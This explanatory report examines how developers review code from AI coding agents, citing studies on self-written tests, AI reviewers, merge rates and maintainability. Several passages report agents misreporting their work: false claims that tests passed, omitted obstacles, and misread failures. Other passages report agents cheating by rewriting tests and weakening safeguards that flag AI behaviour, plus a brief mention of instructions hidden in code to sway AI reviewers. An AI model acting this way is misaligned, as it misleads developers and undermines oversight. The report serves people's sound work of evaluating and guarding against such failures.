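In one case, a peripheral contributor told Copilot that the tests were failing. Copilot replied that it had fixed the problem and all tests now passed, but they still failed. After several more attempts the contributor merged the change with two checks still failing.

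Knowing the project better may make people more careful, but differences between the projects could also explain the gap. Peripheral contributors may work more often in projects that have no automated checks to wait for. A check can also fail for reasons unrelated to the change.

Across the groups, the person who asked for a change was probably the only person who checked it in most cases. To compare the checks, Cynthia and colleagues kept only the pull requests that the same developer had assigned to the agent and merged, which were 6,337 of the 6,819, or 93%. A colleague may have commented on some of these, but only 22% of all the accepted pull requests had any review comments.

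If the hotel's developer worked this way, nobody would ask why the agent had changed an old test. The colleague who asked that question in the original example hadn't spent the afternoon working with the agent and had no reason to assume its explanation was right.

### Looking longer and understanding less

Reviewers are wary of AI-written code, but they don't seem to examine it very differently. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported less initial trust in pull requests written by AI than in those written by people, but they described much the same range of checks for both and gave similar technical reasons for stopping a review.

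*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they each reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. Different participants saw the same passage with and without a label, so differences in the code couldn't affect the comparison.

Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. But the distance their eyes jumped between points didn't change, and these jumps are shorter when people inspect something in detail. Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time but weren't more thorough. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't score whether anyone found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped. Much AI-written code also has no label for reviewers to react to.

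A November 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, suggests that many reviewers know they don't fully understand AI-generated code. It covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. But 58% said they understand the intent of such code without every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

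CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools, paid for the survey and benefits if managers worry about human review. The 26% excludes respondents who were fairly confident. Reviewers have never understood every detail of their colleagues' code, so the 58% would be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for human-written changes.

In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. The share of code that agents review may be much lower. In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, AI review tools appeared on only about a tenth of pull requests.

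### Does delegating weaken the knowledge that review needs?

A reviewer who didn't write the code must understand it some other way, and people usually learn a new tool by using it. Shen and Tamkin ran a randomized trial to test whether AI help interferes with that learning. The 52 participants had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

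Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without it. The paper puts the gap at 4.15 out of 27 points, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned to debug by getting stuck. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and only one with it. The debugging gap is a problem for review because reviewers have to find errors in code as well as understand what it does.

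Scores varied widely with how participants used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who let the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code scored 86%. These groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may simply have been more curious or more capable.

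The trial is more relevant to experienced developers than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary calls the participants "mostly junior", but according to the paper more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had three years' experience or less. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

However, it applies to them only when they are learning something new. If the hotel's developer lets an agent connect the booking site to an unfamiliar payment service, they may be unable to spot a mistake in how the agent used it. The trial didn't measure the loss of existing skills, so it doesn't show that the same developer would forget how the site stores dates. It also lasted only about an hour, and participants were paid a flat fee, told to work quickly and tested immediately afterwards. They might take more trouble to learn on a real project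 where they had to maintain the code.

Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant, because agents require even less participation. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) offers some support. In its experiment, 24 developers worked on an existing code base with either Copilot's chat assistant or its agent. The agent cut their average time by 61.7% but did not significantly improve the correctness of the code. Developers using the agent moved from active collaboration to passive supervision. The experiment measured speed, workload and interaction but not learning, so how much less they learned is still unknown.

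Students who build a whole project with agents may know little about it afterward. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a survey of 33 students, 58% disagreed that they could explain any part of the code to a colleague, and 55% disagreed that they could modify it without the agent. Students who had read more of the code tended to know it better, but the correlation was modest.

AI help doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were mainly among people who asked it to explain concepts. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help worsened later unaided performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. A developer who delegates the date fix could therefore protect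 their knowledge by asking the agent why the arrival date shifts in New York, although this would use up some of the time saved.

### When the agent writes the tests

Automated tests are the most obvious substitute for reading the code, because they take little effort to run on every change. But the agent usually writes them too. If it misunderstands the task, it can put the same mistake in the code and the test.

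Say the hotel lets guests change their arrival date until the day before they arrive. The agent takes this to mean 24 hours before check-in, which is at 3 p.m. It writes code that refuses a change at 6 p.m. the day before, and a test that confirms the refusal. The test passes, and a reviewer who looks only at the test result will approve code that refuses changes the hotel allows.

Agents' finished code seems to commonly pass the tests they wrote themselves but fail the project's. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests as it works and uses them to correct its code. Most of its failures were of this kind.

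*FeatureArc* (2026) compared agents' results on their own tests with their results on hidden tests of the new behavior. When an agent's last run of its own tests passed, its code passed an average of 52.9% of the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% when that run failed. A reviewer who saw only the agent's test results would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the code was right. Even tests that covered every stated requirement could check for the wrong behavior.

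Independent tests are much more informative than tests the agents write themselves. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents rebuilt established utilities without access to the original code. Their version of make, a program that builds other software, passed every test they had written but could build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed the missing features, which took about another week to add and debug.

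A person can provide some of this independence just by trying the result. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested agents on series of 20 coding requests, each building on the last. When an agent's code failed hidden tests, the agent was told only that verification had failed and was allowed one more try. The average share of series that ended with everything working rose from 51% to 59%. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of feedback that didn't name them. The repairs sometimes broke other things, so the developer would also need to rerun the older tests.

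Reviewers could also read the tests closely and skim the code. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared small sets of test files and found that agents' tests were about as strict as people's. However, an analysis script couldn't recognize the form of 11.6% of the checks in agents' tests, compared with 1.5% in people's. A reviewer has to work out whether an unusual check uses one of the project's own helper functions or something the agent made up.

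### Review by a second model

AI reviewers have improved quickly at finding bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. A bug counted as found if the reviewer described it in one of its five most serious comments. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, found 47.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5, from July, found 71.9%.

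Opus 5, with its reasoning setting turned up, found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the change. Those bugs had got past whatever human review took place, so an AI reviewer can catch some bugs that people miss. It did worse on large or mixed changes and on bugs that depended on distant parts of the code. Success rates fell by up to 25.5% on the private code of one large company, where reviewers more often needed to know the wider project.

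These figures measure how many bugs the reviewer finds but don't count its false alarms. Suppose 10 of the hotel's next 100 changes contain a bug and the AI reviewer leaves five comments on each change. The developers would read 500 comments to find about seven bugs. Some of the other comments would be useful, but many might not be. *CR-Bench* (2026) found that pushing a review agent to find more bugs also produced more noise, while an agent pushed less hard missed bugs.

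Deciding whether a change is good enough to merge is harder than listing possible problems. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models pairs of finished implementations, one correct and one wrong, written by the same agent for the same request. The models judged each implementation separately and were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. These cases were hard because the agents that wrote the code had judged it finished, but these are the cases that reach review.

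A comment can also be useful without finding the main fault. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems found about a third, far below the results of Yang and colleagues, perhaps partly because two of the three systems couldn't run code or use tools to explore the project.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) warns that a reviewing model from the same family as the author is likely to miss the same errors. The arithmetic is simple if each of two checks misses a share *m* of bugs and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*. Together they miss

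*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two checks each miss 30% of bugs and their misses are independent, only 9% of bugs get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 19.5% get past both, and at a correlation of 1 the second check adds nothing. Any tendency of models to favor their own work would let more bugs through.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection if several independent agents must all approve a change. This rule lets fewer bad changes through but blocks more good ones. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 20% of good changes, independently of one another, together they will block 49% of them. The paper also concedes that someone could hide instructions in the code telling the AI reviewers to approve it.

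Most firms use an AI reviewer alongside a human one. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what the AI tool flags. This check removes false alarms, but it can't catch bugs the tool missed. The tool may even distract people. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

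### Reading the plan instead of the code

A written plan is easier to read than code, and it gives a human or AI reviewer something to compare the code with. Without a plan, a second model can only check whether the code is consistent with itself. In the eye-tracking experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt shown beside the AI-labelled code as a requirement to check the code against or as background.

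But an agent can plan correctly and still write incorrect code. *FeatureArc* includes cases in which the agent's stated interpretation of a requirement would have passed a check, but its work still missed the specified behavior. In the hotel example, the agent might correctly plan to "allow changes until the day before arrival" and make a mistake only when it turns those words into a time of day.

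The plan also covers only what the agent intends to change, and many failures happen elsewhere. Cuadron and Gupta found that all but one of the models failed most often by breaking behavior that the request didn't involve. A plan for the date page wouldn't mention that the change also stops the confirmation emails. The project's older tests might reveal this, as long as the agent hasn't edited them to match the new behavior.

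### Reading only the risky changes

Reviewers who can't read everything can choose what to read. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose the option to skip review until their record improves.

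Reviewing only the risky changes can leave much more time for each. Suppose the hotel's developers have ten hours to review 100 changes, of which 20 are risky. They can spend six minutes on every change or half an hour on each risky one. Focusing on the risky ones is probably better for catching a serious mistake in the payment code, but if the rules misclassify a quarter of the harmful changes as safe, nobody will read those.

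Developers may not be good at this sorting. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects could spread. Leaving the choice to individuals would also produce uneven results because, in the survey of 203 developers, the autonomy people gave agents depended much more on the person than on the activity.

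Rules based on file type are more consistent, but they can miss indirect risks. For example, an agent that weakens a test makes it easier for a faulty payment change to pass later, though the edit looks harmless because customers never run tests. Testing is also one of the tasks that core contributors most often delegate. A sensible rule would treat any edit to an existing test as risky, even if new tests get only a quick look.

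Yang and colleagues recommend matching review effort to the complexity of the change, for both human and automated review. Their results support this, since AI reviewers miss the most in large and mixed changes. The practice would also give developers a reason to ask agents for smaller changes.

There is little direct evidence that reviewing by risk works. CodeRabbit is describing its own practice, and it sells the tools that review the rest of the code. A firm could test the approach by having people review a random sample of the low-risk changes and counting the serious faults they find. It would also need to record which faults reach customers, but only 22% of the LeadDev respondents said their organizations track this.

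## Is the delegated code correct?

Agents' code often works, but much less of it is good enough to merge. Projects that adopt agents also tend to end up with code that is harder to understand. Nobody knows how often the code causes problems later. Most of the evidence on merging and maintenance comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, so it probably makes today's agents look worse than they are.

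### Four standards of correctness

"Correct" can mean that the code passes its tests, that a maintainer (someone responsible for the project's code) would merge it, that it causes no defects later, or that it stays easy to change. Researchers usually measure only one of these, so two studies can seem to disagree when they measure different things.

Suppose the agent had fixed the hotel's arrival dates by adding 12 hours to each one before the page displays it. Midnight in Greenwich becomes noon, which is the same day in New York, so the new test passes. A maintainer would probably reject the change because it hides the problem without fixing it. If it is merged anyway, guests in New Zealand will see their arrival date a day late, since noon in Greenwich is already the next day there. If the agent adds the 12 hours separately in the confirmation page, the emails and the invoices, a developer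 who later wants to store the dates properly will have to find and remove all three additions.

Correct code can also fail a test. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. If the hotel's test required the page to show "March 5", it would reject a correct page that showed "5 March".

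Passing tests is the easiest standard to check. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

### Success depends on the task

OpenAI reported that coding agents' unaided success rate on its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in November. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35% (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

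Success rates varied widely by task. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

These differences make the trend hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the total, overall success rises from 30% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), lists monitoring among the uses that grew notably between January and August.

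Better models probably also explain part of the rise. Kinniment and colleagues found rapid improvement on METR's own tasks, where no user chooses what to delegate.

Some tasks count as failures because the agent needed a single correction before finishing the job, not because it produced wrong code. This matters most for long tasks. In its September report, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

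An AI classifier judged the outcomes in the September data, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were unclear, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so the two reports aren't directly comparable.

A finished task can still contain poor work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment. A classifier that checks whether an experiment ran would miss both problems.

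### Real work, graded by hand

Epoch AI had AI models do work that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the same standard as human work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

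A few weeks later, Hong (2026) published results for six models, including newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

A model that meets 82% of criteria on average can easily produce no acceptable work, because work usually has to meet all of a task's criteria to be acceptable. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. In practice, some criteria are also harder than others. For example, models often suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

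The complete failure is partly due to how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI can do tends to leave the ones it fails. Agents also did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that depends on judgment, so the overall scores probably understate how well agents write code.

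Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A developer who asks an agent whether its new booking page improves on the old one may therefore get a confident yes even if the old page was better. It would be more reliable to ask someone who wrote neither version, or to measure how many guests complete a booking.

General benchmarks are a poor guide to which model will do better at coding. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but their hand-graded scores are 17 points apart. The previous pair of models showed a smaller mismatch. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

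### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI. The changes were attempts to fix real issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and 265 of them had passed its tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change or ask for corrections, without knowing who or what had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged months or years before, but accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or change their own minds, about what is good enough. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

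On average, the models' benchmark scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rates. Without the adjustment the gap was 35 points.

Some of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't properly fix the issue. The mix of problems changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional changes that passed were still poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Claude models.

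METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, while the people who wrote the 47 human changes could usually revise them before the original merge. An agent told to follow the project's conventions might have avoided many of the rejections. Other conditions favored the agents, since METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests and removed stray debugging files from the agents' work before the review.

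The changes were also small. The human versions altered about 17 lines on average, so the study can't show how maintainers would judge a whole new feature. The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

In everyday use, maintainers accept far more of the agent-written code they receive. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. This is compatible with METR's result because developers can discard or correct an agent's work before they submit it. For example, if an agent produces 100 changes and the developer discards the 40 worst, maintainers who merge 84% of the other 60 will accept about 50 of the original 100.

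The person who asked for a change often merges it too, and may be less strict than METR's reviewers. Maintainers also reject pull requests for reasons other than bad code, such as when they duplicate other work or add something the maintainers no longer want. The number of corrections a change needed would be a better measure of its quality.

Newer models do better on tests that include code quality, but they still fail most of the hardest tasks. The benchmark FrontierCode checks whether a model can complete difficult coding tasks while following the standards of a production code base. According to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*, Anthropic, which makes Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 passed 29.3% of the hardest group of tasks, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5.

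Paying clients are probably stricter than most benchmarks. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an agent's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. The index covers architecture, video and 3D design as well as web apps and data analysis, so agents may do better or worse on software alone.

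### Faults that appear later

A merged change can contain a fault that nobody notices for months. Users care about correctness more than any other standard, and the evidence on it is the weakest.

The best indirect evidence is mildly reassuring, since developers didn't undo a significantly larger share of changes after Cursor made its agent the default. But developers fix many faults with a new change rather than by undoing the old one, so faults could have increased even if the share of undone changes stayed stable.

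Wu and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant ran on an early model, and a current one would probably write safer code. Developers may still be overconfident, though, because normal use of a program doesn't reveal its security flaws.

Some agent-written changes also weaken the checks that would catch other faults. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. The equivalent in the hotel's code would be an agent switching off an alert about failed payments while tidying up the error messages. The change would break nothing, but the next payment fault would last longer because the alert would be off.

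A direct study would trace each bug to the change that introduced it, then compare how often agents' and people's changes introduce bugs. It would need to match the changes by age, because people have had less time to find bugs in newer code, and by importance, because a bug in the payment code gets noticed sooner than one in an unused settings page. The comparison would still be imprecise, because some changes counted as people's would have been written with agents they didn't disclose using.

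### Is the code still easy to change?

Two studies from Carnegie Mellon University provide the best evidence on maintenance. Both followed open-source projects before and after they adopted AI tools and compared them with projects that hadn't. The researchers matched projects by language and by how their activity had changed over the previous months, so that a fast-growing project was compared with another fast-growing one.

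They then measured the code each month with SonarQube, a program that counts warnings about possible reliability, security and maintenance problems. Some of these warnings are false alarms. SonarQube also scores cognitive complexity, or how hard the code is for a person to follow. For example, five conditions nested inside one another score much higher than five in a row.

He et al. compared 807 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 others. They dated each adoption by the first Cursor settings file in the project's history. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) covers projects with at least ten pull requests from autonomous agents. In 401 of these, agents were the first AI tool to leave a trace, while the other 167 had already used an AI code editor.

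| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents as the first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +4%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | +1%* |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +17%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +41% | +35% | +35% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +8%* | +8%* | −7%* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Cursor sped projects up only briefly. They added almost four times as many lines in the first month and 48% more in the second, but showed no significant gain after that. Warnings and complexity stayed high. The projects that started with agents were still adding roughly 50% to 110% more lines per month half a year later.

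The evidence that Cursor increases complexity is stronger than the evidence that it increases warnings. Larger projects have more of both, so He and colleagues adjusted for the number of lines. They also ran a second model that adjusted for how much code developers had added that month and for the previous month's level of warnings or complexity. In this model, Cursor had no detectable immediate effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. The model estimates only the immediate effect, so larger effects could build up over several months.

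He and colleagues also argue that the added complexity and warnings are a major reason the speed gains faded. Projects with more complex code added less code the following month. If the coefficient is read in percentage terms, 41% more complexity would reduce the next month's new lines by about 22%, which is considerable but far too small to cancel a near-quadrupling. Developers may also have finished a backlog of easy work in the first two months, or lost interest in Cursor, which the researchers couldn't detect.

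Teams may also adopt Cursor when they are about to build something ambitious, which would be more complex even without Cursor. However, the effects on quality were stronger in projects where Cursor's users made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor was responsible.

In the study of autonomous agents, projects that already used an AI editor had significantly higher complexity than expected two months before their first pull request from an agent, so the agent can't have caused that difference. Agarwal and colleagues consider such early differences too isolated to undermine their results. But these projects were also compared with only 92 others, so the 35% figure for them is less reliable than the same figure for projects that started with agents.

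Half the projects in the Cursor study had three contributors or fewer, and many of these probably had nobody to object to a clumsy change. A company whose reviewers send back a quarter of all pull requests might accumulate less complexity, though it would spend more time on review.

Both studies end in 2025, and later models may write simpler code. Developers can also use agents to simplify existing code, which many teams never find time to do. Neither study shows whether this has begun to reduce complexity.

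Complexity probably still matters when agents do the maintenance, even though SonarQube scores how hard code is for people and an agent can read a thousand tangled lines faster than a person can. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents often break behavior that the request didn't involve, and such mistakes are presumably more likely when every part of the code depends on several others. A researcher could test this by asking the same agent to make the same change in a simple and a tangled version of one program.

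### Can you trust an agent's own report?

At the end of a task, an agent usually summarizes what it did. A developer who doesn't read the code relies heavily on this summary, which can be wrong in several ways.

An agent may misinterpret its own mistake. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Hong and colleagues found that it then reported these failures as a key result about the models' abilities. Anyone who read only the conclusions would have been misled about the models, because the failures came from the faulty setup.

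An agent may also claim success despite evidence of failure, as Copilot did when it told a contributor that all tests passed while some still failed. This is the easiest kind of false report to catch, because the developer can rerun the tests.

Omissions are harder to notice. For example, an agent building a hotel's page for changing arrival dates might be unable to find the file with next season's prices, make every change free, and report that the page is finished. The page would work in a demonstration, but the hotel would lose money until someone compared the bills with the price list. If the agent had mentioned the missing file, the developer could have supplied it in a minute.

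OpenAI tested for such omissions before it released two models in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. Developers who use other agents could try similar instructions, such as asking for a list of everything the agent skipped, assumed or couldn't test.

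An agent can also cheat, for example by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If these rates applied to ordinary work, a developer who delegated 25 tasks a week would encounter cheating about once every five weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra, once a week with Fable 5.2 and twice a week with Gemini 4 Neon. The rates may not apply, because Gray Swan's scenarios are safety tests and everyday tasks may offer less reason or opportunity to cheat. The choice of model still matters, since the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest.

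GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in these scenarios, but it was one of the two models that left more obstacles out of their reports in OpenAI's tests. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, according to system card passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real work.

### How many faults get through

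The number of faults that reach users depends on how much code people review as well as on how good it is:

escaped faults = changes × fault rate × (1 − share caught).

Suppose the hotel's developers used to make 100 changes a month, 10% of them had a fault, and review caught 60% of the faults. Four faults a month reached the guests. With agents, the developers make 180 changes. The fault rate is still 10%, but the reviewers have less time for each change and catch only 45% of the faults. Now

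180 × 0.10 × 0.55 = 9.9

faults get through. The code is no worse than before, yet guests encounter about two and a half times as many faults.

Even if a better model halved the fault rate to 5%, about five faults would still get through each month, one more than before the hotel had agents. To get back to four, the fault rate would have to fall to about 4%, or reviewers would have to catch 78% of the faults at the original rate. Catching that many would be difficult, since reviewers caught 60% when they had far less to read.

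A second check can do more. If the fault rate stayed at 10% and an AI reviewer caught 64% of the faults people missed, the 9.9 would fall to about 3.6. Claude Opus 5 found 64% of bugs that people had discovered only after merging, but the hotel's bugs might be harder to find, and someone would have to deal with the false alarms.

False reports from agents reduce the share of faults that reviewers catch. A reviewer who reads that the page is finished and all tests pass has less reason to look for the missing prices. If such reports reduced the share caught from 45% to 35%, the faults that escape review would rise from 9.9 to 11.7, even though the code was the same.

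Although the total rises by one fault a month, each change is safer after the fault rate halves, since 2.75% of changes let a fault through, compared with 4% at the start. The hotel may reasonably accept the extra fault if the 80 extra changes are worth having. It shouldn't if the fault is likely to be in the payment code and the extra changes mostly adjust the page's colors.
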